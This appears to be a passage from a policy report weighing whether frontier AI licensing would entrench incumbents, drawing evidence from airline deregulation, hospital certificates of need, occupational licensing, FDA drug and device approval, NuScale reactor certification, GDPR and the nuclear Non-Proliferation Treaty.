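The US Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out federal control of fares and entry but left safety regulation in place, so it came close to an experiment separating the effects of the two. By 1984, 47 new airlines had joined the 23 jet carriers of the regulated era. The newcomers still had to satisfy the safety regulator, so safety approval cannot have kept them all out before. Borenstein and Rose report that deregulation did not affect safety levels.

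Most of the new airlines soon failed or were sold to competitors. Only two that had started interstate service by 1984, Southwest and America West, were still flying thirty years later, and America West had taken the name of a rival it bought. Eighteen more independent airlines started between 1993 and 1995, but only two were still operating in 2012. Six of the 23 older carriers survived to the end of 2011 and together held 59% of the domestic market. Several had received their first certificates in 1938. The advantage of a head start can evidently last for decades after the rule that protected it ends, although many of the older carriers also disappeared.

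Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares, so that a monopoly scores 1 and two equal competitors score 0.5. The average airline route's score fell from about 0.55 in 1980 to 0.41 in 1986, roughly equivalent to going from fewer than two equal competitors to about two and a half. Concentration then rose in the late 1980s and the 1990s, and the average was about 0.46 in 2008–11.

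Concentration returned for several reasons. Antitrust officials allowed many mergers in the mid-1980s, and airlines reorganised their flights around hub airports, most of which had room for only one large operator. Frequent-flyer programmes also discouraged customers from switching. Few people had predicted the hubs or the loyalty programmes. The American Prospect (1992) argued that the deregulators had been wrong to think airlines could be efficient without being big. This resembles the natural monopoly argument about frontier AI, and the airline record gives it some support, since ending the licence did not produce a large, lasting group of competitors. But even after the mergers, the average route was less concentrated than in 1980.

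Deregulation's effect on fares is hard to establish. Fares per mile fell by 2.0% a year after inflation in the decade after deregulation, but they had fallen by 2.1% a year in the decade before it. A better comparison uses the Board's last formula for setting fares. Actual fares in 2011 were about 26% lower than the formula would have produced, which suggests that passengers gained around $31 billion that year. However, the formula is based on planes being 55% full, and by 2011 they were 83% full. Correcting for this eliminates the whole gain. The correction may go too far, since planes were fuller partly because airlines could now cut prices to fill them. Borenstein and Rose conclude that there is little reason to second-guess deregulation, which seems right, but the size of the benefit depends on what the Board would have done if it had survived.

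### Hospitals and certificates of need

American states applied a test of need to hospitals in the 1970s, with encouragement from the federal government. Under a certificate-of-need law, a hospital needs the state's approval before it invests in an expensive service such as heart surgery. Lawmakers feared a "medical arms race" in which hospitals would buy costly equipment to compete and then overtreat patients to pay for it. Many states weakened or abolished these laws in the 1980s as federal funding for them declined.

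A respectable economic argument supports such a test. A new hospital earns part of its profit by taking patients from other hospitals, which is no gain to the public, but its new operating theatre still costs money to build. Hospitals may therefore build more theatres than anyone needs. The same argument could apply to AI companies that each spend billions of dollars training similar models.

Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad (2009), in *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry*, tested the argument on heart bypass surgery in Pennsylvania, which repealed its law in December 1996. Forty-three hospitals offered the operation then. By 2003, another 23 had started and three had stopped, leaving 63. Comparison with growth in New York and New Jersey, which kept their laws, suggests that repeal was responsible for between 10 and 16 of the 23 new entrants.

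The number of bypass operations in Pennsylvania stayed roughly flat for several years and then fell, much as in the other two states, so the feared surge in surgery did not happen. The new hospitals mostly took patients from the old ones.

New hospitals also shifted operations towards better surgeons. Cutler and colleagues used the records of 89,406 operations to rank surgeons by their patients' death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were. In areas where new hospitals had taken up to a tenth of the market, the average surgeon in the top tenth gained 2.6 percentage points of market share relative to an ordinary surgeon, a large change given that those surgeons had an average share of only 4.9%. Cutler and colleagues suggest that when there are few hospitals, each has less reason to compete for the best surgeons, who can demand more of the profit.

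The shift saved about 11 lives a year, but the new programmes cost between $120 million and $280 million to set up. If a programme lasts 15 years, that is roughly $100,000 to $240,000 for each additional year of healthy life. Economists usually value such a year at close to that amount, so Cutler and colleagues judge that the repeal left the public as a whole about as well off as before.

The test of need protected incumbents without preventing the waste it was meant to prevent, at least as measured by the number of operations, but abolishing it brought the public little benefit. Cutler and colleagues had no data on prices. Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people, set the price for more than half of the patients, so new hospitals could not attract those patients by charging less. AI companies set their own prices, so a licence that kept out a competitor could harm customers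 more than Pennsylvania's law did. This evidence covers only one operation in one state, and other services may have turned out differently.

Some people also worried that the established hospitals used profits from heart surgery to pay for poorer patients' care. Before the repeal, patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, made up 15% of admissions at those hospitals and 10% at the hospitals that later entered the market. The established hospitals lost money in much of the late 1990s but were profitable again by 2002. An AI company that asked for protection because it spends more on safety research than its rivals would be making a similar argument, and officials would have reason to check whether it needed the help.

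### Occupations, where the test is mostly competence

About one in five working Americans needs or holds a government licence for an occupation. Applicants usually have to complete training and pass an examination, but the state does not consider whether the town needs another electrician. In this respect, the licences that AI companies have proposed resemble occupational licences more than airline or hospital certificates.

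Licensed workers earn more than similar unlicensed ones. *The Prevalence and Effects of Occupational Licensing* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2008) put the difference at about 15%, roughly the same as for union membership. Their later paper, *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (2013), used a specially designed national survey, in which 29% of employees had a licence, and found a difference of about 18%. Government certification had a much smaller effect. Certification shows customers that a worker has met a standard, but people without it may still do the job. Licensed workers therefore seem to earn more at least partly because licences keep others out, though licences may also require more training.

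Licensed workers may differ from unlicensed ones in ways that a survey misses. A Cato Institute research brief on related work by Gittleman, Klee and Kleiner leaves open whether licensed workers earn more because they have restricted supply or because customers value their reputation.

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, avoid part of this problem by comparing states instead of individuals. Minnesota licenses dental assistants, for example, but Wisconsin does not. Using survey answers from 624,723 workers between 2015 and 2018, they calculated the share of workers in each occupation who had a licence in each state. They then tested whether pay and employment differed where that share was unusually high for both the occupation and the state. The method assumes that states which license an occupation don't differ in some other way that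 affects it.

By one estimate, licensing a whole occupation raises hourly wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and reduces the number of people working in it by 29%. These figures are probably somewhat too large, because some workers misreport whether they have a licence. Correcting for this would shrink them by at most 30%, so the fall in employment would still be at least about a fifth. Even a requirement that anybody may meet can keep out a lot of people, because meeting it takes time and money.

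The study infers quality from how much more customers are willing to pay for licensed workers, and this increase offsets only 80% of the rise in price. The workers' higher wages cover about 60% of what the required training costs them. Overall, licensing reduces the value that workers and customers get from the occupation by about 12%, and workers bear most of the loss. Some workers may still have good reason to support licensing. Kleiner and Soltas point out that under grandfathering, existing workers get the higher wages and only later entrants have to do the training.

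These results come from occupations that some states license and others don't, so they are weak evidence about doctors and lawyers, who need a licence everywhere. When Kleiner and Soltas extend their estimates to such occupations, they find that licensing raises what customers will pay by about 50%, enough to make it worthwhile. Their calculation also leaves out harm to third parties, such as someone who walks past a badly run building site. An AI licence is mainly meant to prevent that kind of harm, such as an engineered pandemic whose victims may never have bought the model that helped to cause it. The occupational studies are therefore stronger evidence that licences keep people out than that AI licences wouldn't be worthwhile.

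### Which protective features appear in AI proposals

A test of need was the most powerful barrier to entry in the airline and hospital regimes, and most AI proposals do not contain one. Under Altman's 2023 plan, Amodei's five principles and the procedure in *Certified Safe*, the test is whether a model or its developer is safe enough. The clear exception is the Multinational AGI Consortium, a proposal based on the premise that the world needs only one developer of advanced AI.

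The FRONTIER Act's weighing of benefits against catastrophic risk could still introduce a test of need indirectly. Suppose an established company has released a model, and a newcomer then builds one that is just as capable and just as risky. A verifier who counts only the benefits that customers cannot already get will find almost none in the second model, and may reject it for a risk that was acceptable in the first. The newcomer would then fail because of its competitor, as applicants did under the Civil Aeronautics Board. Congress could prevent this by telling verifiers to judge a model's benefits as if no similar model were available.

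Proposals to slow the frontier raise a related problem. Airline officials in the 1930s thought too much competition would ruin the service, and supporters of pacing think competition makes AI companies careless. Amodei's thresholds concern capabilities and safeguards, so a newcomer would not have to show that Anthropic's sales would be unharmed. But an agency that regards the race as dangerous may come to see each new competitor as a danger. Even if the concern about haste is much better founded than the one about airlines was, it would be sensible to bar the agency from rejecting applicants because it thinks there are already enough developers.

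None of these proposals gives incumbents a formal right to oppose a newcomer's application, but one might develop through ordinary administrative procedure if the agency held hearings or let competitors challenge its decisions in court. Amodei wants a well-defined process, but rules that protect applicants from secret or arbitrary decisions can also give their rivals more chances to intervene. Rivals may know of dangers that officials have missed, so the law could admit their evidence about safety but exclude complaints about lost business. The airlines' objections were so effective because regulators took lost business into account.

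Occupational licensing boards are often made up of licence holders, which risks letting practitioners decide what outsiders may do. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against the board. The FRONTIER Act's independent verifiers and the government agency in Amodei's plan would largely avoid this risk. The body modelled on FINRA that David Sacks attacked would come closer to an occupational board, since stockbroking firms elect part of FINRA's board. If the leading AI companies chose some of the people who approved models, a newcomer could meet every published safety standard and still have to persuade people its competitors had chosen.

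## Safety approval and compliance costs: drugs, medical devices, reactors and data protection

Regulators of drugs, medical devices and nuclear reactors apply a safety test, as most AI licensing schemes would, so their record is a better guide than that of the airline and hospital regulators. Economists have measured the effects of regulation on drug and device makers in some detail but know much less about its effects on reactor suppliers. The best measurements of how a costly rule affects digital markets come from studies of the European Union's data protection regulation, although it is not a licence.

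### The 1962 drug law

In 1937 an American company began selling a liquid version of a common drug for throat infections after testing only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, according to *Certified Safe*. The next year Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. The FDA had up to 180 days to veto the drug. If it didn't, the company could start selling it.

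The 1962 amendments turned the FDA's veto over new drugs into a licence by removing the deadline, so a company could not sell a drug until the FDA approved it. Companies also had to prove that a drug worked as claimed and submit plans for their clinical trials, which the FDA could change or stop. Congress acted after thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, points out that the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, although some American doctors had received it for experimental use. The episode is good evidence for safety review, but weaker evidence that the review needed to be as strict as the 1962 amendments made it.

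Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs based on a formula nobody has sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. The number had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the 1962 amendments passed, so he estimated what would have happened without them. He fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962, using the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and he attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 a year to the amendments.

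Fifteen years is not much data for an equation like Peltzman's, but a comparison with Britain supports it. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. If the ratio had stayed at 1.13, the United States would have introduced roughly twice as many new drugs in the later period as it did. Peltzman's equation implies almost three times as many. The comparison also makes it less likely that the American decline happened because chemists everywhere had run out of easy discoveries.

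The law does not seem to have been very selective about which new drugs it kept off the market. Witnesses at the congressional hearings had complained about minor variants of existing drugs that companies sold with exaggerated claims. New combinations and duplicates fell by 68%, but new chemical entities, which include almost all the important advances, also fell by 61%. Peltzman estimated that patients lost far more from good drugs that never appeared than they saved by not buying bad ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

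That figure excludes any effect on safety, which he studied separately. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on the paper in the same journal. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that people who worked on drug policy gave such research.

### Who lost and who gained

Peltzman studied the industry as a whole, while Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, grouped companies by research spending, again using Britain to estimate what might have happened without the FDA's rules. The research productivity of smaller American companies collapsed. The largest companies became only moderately less productive and apparently benefited overall, because they faced less competition and sold more. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, likewise found that innovation had become more concentrated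 in large multinational companies.

Thomas's result is the clearest real example of the theory that an incumbent can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. It is more troubling for supporters of AI licences than the airline evidence, because the FDA was judging safety and effectiveness and had no duty to protect existing companies. However, the drug rules applied to small and large companies alike, and Congress could hardly have exempted small companies, because their pills can poison a patient as easily as a large company's. Whether lawmakers can exempt small AI developers depends on whether those developers can build dangerous models.

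Large companies also get through the FDA's review faster. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) followed 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000, including drugs that the agency had not approved. After 15 months, the FDA had approved more than 40% of applications from companies with sales above $13.4 billion and 15% of those from small companies. A company with sales of $5.8 billion could expect to wait about two months less than one with sales of $2.1 billion.

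Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA's familiarity with large companies accounted for 30–55% of those companies' advantage. They found no consistent evidence that lobbying explained it when they looked at companies' lobbying budgets, age and nationality. The FDA cannot directly see how careful a company is, but it learns something from each application. A company that had made about six more applications than another waited around three months less. They argue that a company the FDA knows well may do better than an unfamiliar one even if its safety record is slightly below average.

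Drugs that entered a market later also waited longer for FDA approval. In *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues (2010) studied 1,080 new drugs that companies submitted between 1950 and 2006 and the FDA later approved. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry added 3.6 months to the wait. Because of the logarithm, the step from first to second counts for more than the step from ninth to tenth.

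Their explanation is that patients and their advocates press the FDA to hurry while a disease has no treatment, but ease off once a reasonably good drug is available. The earlier working paper gives the example of AIDS, where campaigning for approvals declined after the FDA approved AZT in 1987. Later treatments were arguably better, but most waited longer for approval. The advantage of being early varied by disease but little by company, which is evidence against capture. This advantage also appears to have grown after 1962.

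The 2010 study leaves out unapproved drugs. Carpenter and colleagues had warned about this weakness in the working paper, where company size seemed to matter only about half as much when they left those drugs out. Neither study includes drugs that companies abandoned before applying, so both could miss much of the harm to small companies. Even so, the results suggest that an honest agency can favour incumbents without anybody bribing or lobbying it. An AI agency would know the leading developers best, and the public would probably be less impatient for the sixth powerful model than for the first.

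### Devices, where pioneers wait longer

In medical devices, by contrast, Stern (2017), *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the pioneer in a new category spends 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than later entrants. This implies about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for a follower. An earlier version of the study compared each pioneer with the first follower, using approvals from 1977 to 2007. Stern estimates that the extra wait costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

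The pioneers' devices waited longer for approval, but approval times were largely unrelated to technical novelty. They fell when the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device. A pioneer therefore bears much of the burden of teaching officials what to look for, and its competitors benefit. Drug review has less of this problem because, as Stern explains in FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, drugs are fairly similar to one another and the government has regulated them for decades. Devices vary much more and have a shorter regulatory history.

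This weakens the claim that approval favours whoever is first. Suppose one AI developer is six months ahead of another. Officials take nine months to review the leader's model, because it has abilities they have never tested before, but six months to review the follower's, because they can reuse the tests. The lead then shrinks from six months to three. A new AI agency would begin without guidelines, so at first it might treat leaders as the FDA treats device pioneers. After reviewing several models, it could become more like the drug regulators and decide faster for companies it knew.

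But a pioneer may not be an incumbent. Stern found that small companies were less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if a long wait is harder on companies short of money. A newcomer with an unusual way of making AI safe might face the pioneer's long review even if its model were less capable than the leaders'. Clear published guidelines would help the newcomer, provided they covered more than the leaders' methods.

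*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examines what happens when the FDA relaxes its rules for medical devices. American law divides these devices into three classes. A Class III device generally needs approval backed by clinical evidence, which costs an average of $75 million according to a survey of mostly young companies. A Class II device usually only has to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route costs an average of $24 million and delays the device by ten months. For most Class I devices, the company only has to register its factory.

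Rogers compared device types that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it left alone.

| Change | New patents and applications | Companies new to the FDA | Serious injuries and malfunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to Class II | Up 140–315% | Up 600% | No significant change |
| Class II to Class I | Modest rise in patents | Up 72% | Fell |

Innovation increased most among smaller companies with little experience of regulation. When devices moved to Class I, the number of established device makers entering the market did not change, and the price of outpatient procedures using the devices fell by 32%. Experience with the FDA had evidently helped the established companies, and newcomers could not easily get it from others.

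The improvement in safety is more surprising. Rogers attributes it partly to lawsuits. In Class I, manufacturers lost the legal defence that regulatory clearance had given them, so they had more reason to prevent injuries. The gains came mainly from large companies, because a small company can go bankrupt instead of paying damages. This gives some support to critics who prefer liability to licences, but it may not apply to catastrophes. No AI company could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic, so for the worst harms even the richest developer would be in the same position as Rogers's small companies.

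The devices in his study were also established types with well-understood faults. He thinks relaxing the rules early, while manufacturers are still discovering how a device can fail, may increase both innovation and risk. Frontier AI is still at that stage. His results are better evidence for relaxing AI licensing requirements once officials understand a class of models than for never introducing them.

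Testing also benefits sellers. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the United States with the European Union, which required less testing of high-risk heart devices. In their model, the market would collapse from uncertainty about quality if buyers had no test results. American policy was indistinguishable from the policy with the greatest total benefit, while Europe would have gained from more testing. A licence could similarly help an unknown AI developer, because a hospital unfamiliar with the company could rely on the government's tests.

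Europe has since tightened its rules. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes that, until 2026, the claim that the resulting delays reduced innovation rested largely on companies' own reports. Critics of AI licences will probably face the same difficulty, since companies that dislike a rule have reason to exaggerate its harms.

### Certifying a reactor

A company that wants to sell a reactor design in the United States can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to certify it. The company submits the design with test results and safety analyses. NRC staff ask questions, audit the company's work and do some of their own calculations, and an advisory committee of experts also reviews the design. If the commission is satisfied, it issues the certification as a regulation. A power company can then use the design without arguing about its safety again, but it still needs a licence to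 build and run a reactor at a particular site.

NuScale Power, which designs small reactors, began talks with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in April 2008. It applied for certification at the end of 2016, and the staff finished their review in August 2020, within the 42 months they had planned, according to the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022). The certification took effect in February 2023, nearly 15 years after the first talks. Fortune (2023) reported that the application package came with more than two million pages of supporting material. NuScale said the application took over $500 million and two million hours of work, according to Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval*.

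The government's fee was probably only a small part of that. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives an average of 179,395 staff hours for a design certification, which comes to about $57 million at the 2024 rate of $317 an hour. NuScale spent most of the rest on its own engineering and paperwork, and it would have needed some of the engineering even without a regulator. The company had not finished designing the pipes when it applied, and tests of a valve in the emergency cooling system led to many changes during the review.

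Some of the money also made the reactor safer. The staff kept a list of 29 especially difficult issues. One problem that led to design changes was that the chain reaction might restart after the emergency cooling system had operated. The cost of fixing such a fault is hard to count as a burden of regulation. The delay still mattered commercially. McGough (2014), speaking for NuScale, told a committee of the House of Representatives that uncertainty about the time and process of licensing was one of the project's highest remaining risks.

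At the end of December 2022, weeks before the certification of its reactor took effect, NuScale applied for approval of a larger version that it wanted to sell instead, according to IEER (2023), a research institute critical of the project. Approvals that no longer match the product would be a more serious problem for AI developers, who update their systems frequently.

NuScale's reactor was the seventh design approved for use in the United States, and the other six were large conventional reactors. The seven designs came from about five suppliers, most of them long established. There could be so few suppliers because certification kept newcomers out or simply because reactors were too expensive for most companies to develop, and we can't tell which from the number of suppliers alone.

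American power companies had stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s, about a decade before the government created the certification procedure, so certification did not start the decline of nuclear power. Earlier licensing probably contributed, because safety rules changed while plants were being built and the changes were expensive. But interest rates were also high, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than power companies had expected.

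More recently, the commission completed licence reviews for 14 new reactors, but only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were operating by the end of 2024. The owners of two others, in South Carolina, had licences but abandoned the half-built plant in 2017 after its costs rose. NuScale's first planned power station also failed after the company had obtained certification. Atomic Insights' *Why did the Carbon Free Power Project get cancelled?* reports that the federal government had agreed to contribute up to $1.355 billion. Getting permission was slow and expensive for all these projects, but the ones that failed did so for other reasons. Any warning about AI licences based on nuclear power should therefore exclude the effects of construction costs, whose only close equivalent in AI is the price of chips and data centres.

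### Data protection and small suppliers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect on 25 May 2018. It sets rules for organisations that handle personal data about people in Europe, and officials can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual sales for serious violations. Websites and apps don't need approval before they launch, so any effect on competition comes from compliance costs and the fear of fines, rather than from the delay a licence would add.

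In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg measured how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected web vendors, the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. The study recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of vendors for visitors from the EU had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, and market concentration, calculated from vendors' shares, rose by 17%. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained relative share.

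A website can be held responsible for what its vendors do with visitors' data, so it may feel safer with a famous company. A small vendor could therefore lose customers even if it obeyed every rule. AI customers might react the same way to a vague law, especially if they could be punished for choosing the wrong supplier. A licence could reduce this problem, because a licensed newcomer would have proof that it met the standard.

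Overall vendor use and concentration had returned to about their earlier levels by the end of 2018, although the effect persisted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely. Small vendors may have learned to comply, or websites may have stopped worrying when few fines followed. If the second explanation is right, a strictly enforced licence might have a more lasting effect on concentration.

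Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and two co-authors found a larger effect on apps in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Their model of the market implied that, in the long run, GDPR reduced both app use and the benefit to users, leaving privacy aside, by about a third.

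As with drugs in 1962, the harm depends largely on which products were lost. Many of the apps that disappeared probably had few users, and some may have treated people's data badly, which the regulation was meant to prevent. Janssen and colleagues are more worried about the apps that nobody launched. Developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so fewer attempts mean fewer successes. This evidence is weaker than the comparisons between Britain and the United States, because app developers sell worldwide and it is hard to find a group that the regulation did not affect. Google also removed apps for its own reasons during these years. A loss of a third is too large to dismiss, but the accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the study separates the regulation's effect from other changes in 2018.

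### How closely these cases resemble frontier AI

| | Number of applicants | Speed of change | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Many companies, working on hundreds of diseases | A drug can sell for a decade or more | Mostly patients |
| Devices | Many companies and thousands of device types | Faster, with frequent small changes | Mostly patients |
| Reactors | Seven certified designs in about 30 years | A plant runs for decades | Neighbours as well as owners |
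| Apps and web vendors | Millions of apps and many vendors | Weeks or months | Users, and people whose data others share |
| Frontier AI | About five very large developers, with others behind them | New models every few months | Often people who never used the model |

Frontier AI is closest to reactors in number of applicants. An agency with five or six applicants could get to know each of them well, but a new applicant would then seem less familiar by comparison. Arriving early might also be a bigger advantage than it is for drugs. Carpenter and colleagues grouped drugs under more than 300 diseases, and a company that was late with a heart drug could still be first with a cancer drug. A general-purpose model competes in nearly every use at once, so a late developer has few separate markets where it could be first.

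In return for the wait, drug companies also get a fixed period in which the FDA protects their newly approved drugs from competing applications, such as 7 years for drugs for rare diseases and 12 for biological medicines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Exclusivity Reform in the 115th Congress*. None of the main AI proposals offers developers such protection. The first developer to get an AI licence would therefore be less protected from competitors than a drug company is, but a small developer would also find it harder to persuade investors to pay for a long review.

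Reactors differ from AI most in speed. NuScale's review took 42 months, more than twice the 18 months for which a model sells in the earlier example of two developers. An AI licence that took as long would keep every model off the market until it was obsolete. The cost would matter much less to the leading companies. NuScale's $500 million is 5% of the $10 billion in AI spending over three years that puts a company in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act, but a developer with $200 million to spend on training could not afford it.

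The drug and device studies are least useful for deciding whether an AI licence would be worth its cost. Peltzman's drug study and Grennan and Town's device study, like the occupational studies, measured benefits to the people who buy or use a product, not to outsiders. This omission matters less for drugs than for AI, because a bad drug harms the patient who takes it, and demand for the drug reflects much of the danger once doctors have learned about it. The omission does not weaken Thomas's finding about who gains from strict approval, because a rule costs a small developer the same whoever it protects.

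The data protection studies cover digital markets that change quickly, but most of the businesses in them are tiny compared with a frontier developer. A compliance cost that would close a one-person app business would matter little to OpenAI. The studies are more relevant to rules that apply well beyond frontier developers, such as a requirement that a start-up modifying an open-weight model meet the same duties as the company that trained it.

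## How latecomer states fared under nuclear, ozone, satellite and seabed rules

Treaties offer better evidence than national regulators on how an international AI licence might affect states. Governments have agreed rules for nuclear weapons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, satellite orbits and minerals on the deep seabed. In each case a few countries were well ahead when the rules began, and the others wanted something in return for accepting the rules. Only the seabed rules create a licence in the strict sense, because a miner needs a contract from an international authority before it can start. The nuclear rules are closer to a ban with exceptions, the ozone rules to a timetable for phasing out chemicals, and the satellite rules to a queue for orbits.

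### Two classes of nuclear state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*) bars these five from helping anyone else get nuclear weapons. Every other member promises not to make or acquire them, and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all its peaceful nuclear activities. The treaty does not impose those checks on the five.

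This is an extreme form of grandfathering, since a latecomer cannot meet a deadline that has already passed. India exploded a device in 1974 but still does not count as a nuclear-weapon state. An amendment could change the date, but it would need the votes of a majority of the treaty's members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then on the IAEA's board.

The other countries received two main promises in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Members that are able to help should do so, especially in developing areas. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

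Neither promise includes a sum of money or a date. By contrast, countries without nuclear weapons that joined at the start had 180 days to begin negotiating an inspection agreement and another 18 months to bring it into force. Article V was more specific than the two promises, offering nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes at a price that excluded research costs. Engineers had hoped to dig canals and harbours this way, but the idea lost support and no country ever received the service.

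### What the peaceful technology amounted to

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop latecomers from building a civil nuclear industry. South Korea joined in 1975, bought reactors from American, Canadian and French companies, learned to build its own, and in 2009 won a contract to build four reactors in the United Arab Emirates. Few poorer countries could afford to do the same.

For most of them, Article IV has mainly meant the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which provides training and equipment for uses such as radiotherapy and pest control. In the early 2020s the programme's fundraising target was around €90 million a year in voluntary contributions for more than 140 countries, or a little over €600,000 each. That is enough for useful projects but not for a nuclear industry. Countries that disagreed with the United States were more likely to receive help, and received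 more, when they sat on the IAEA's board or had just made important nuclear concessions. They seem to have got some of this aid through bargaining and not simply because the treaty entitled them to it.

Exporters later narrowed the promise. India's 1974 nuclear explosion used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed to restrict sales of plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, because these can make material for bombs as well as fuel. In 1992 they also began to require, for most sales, that the buyer accept inspections of all its nuclear activities. A country could therefore comply fully with the treaty and still be unable to buy the most valuable technology.

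The exporters had a real safety problem, though they may have exaggerated parts of it. Many opponents of proliferation think civil nuclear help gives developing countries the skills to build weapons. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that it often hampers their capacity to build them. Even if he is right about such help in general, his argument gives little reason to think that selling an enrichment plant is safer.

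In 2008, after the United States pressed for the change, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its inspection condition for nuclear imports. India could then buy foreign reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons, although it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that had agreed not to build nuclear weapons in return for civil technology had good reason to feel cheated.

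### The promise to disarm

The world had around 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2025 it had 12,241, according to a Swedish research institute's figures reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Most of the reduction followed agreements between Washington and Moscow at the end of the Cold War, so Article VI deserves limited credit. The United States and Russia still held 90% of the warheads, and New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, expired in February 2026.

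India tested more nuclear weapons in 1998. Later that year, Singh (1998), a senior adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He called the rules discriminatory because they approved the weapons of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council while the "have-nots" got lectures about disarmament. He also argued that India was caught between two nuclear powers, China and Pakistan. India wanted the bomb for its own security, so its objection was self-interested, but Singh's description of the two classes of states is accurate.

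In the 1960s, China denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a superpower plot to keep a monopoly on nuclear weapons. It joined in 1992, with all the rights of a nuclear-weapon state. A challenger's objection to an unequal rule may fade once the rule favours it, and Beijing's calls for equal rights in AI may fade in the same way.

Members normally review the treaty every five years. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the May 2026 review was the third in a row to fail. By then the draft no longer called for Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START. The conference's president called the result "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* argues that governments increasingly treat the treaty's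 promises as separate obligations, though they were meant to support one another.

However, broken promises to latecomers were probably not the immediate cause of the 2026 failure. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes it mainly to the conflict over Iran and also mentions disputes about North Korea and Ukraine. Russia, China and Iran blocked even an agreement on how to improve future reviews.

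### Whether the treaty kept the ranking in place

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, only four more than in 1967. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea is the only country to have joined and then withdrawn, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes. No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

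That record does not prove that the treaty limited proliferation. Nuclear weapons are expensive, and many governments never wanted them. The United States protected allies such as Japan and West Germany, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop work that could have led to weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 statistical studies linked the treaty with less proliferation, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant link.

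The main difficulty in judging the treaty's effect is that countries choose whether to join. Suppose that 90 out of 100 countries don't want a bomb, and all of them join. The other 10 want one, and 2 of them join anyway. If the treaty changes nobody's behaviour, 2 of the 92 members will try to build a bomb, as will all 8 non-members. Comparing the two groups would make the treaty look extremely effective even though it had achieved nothing.

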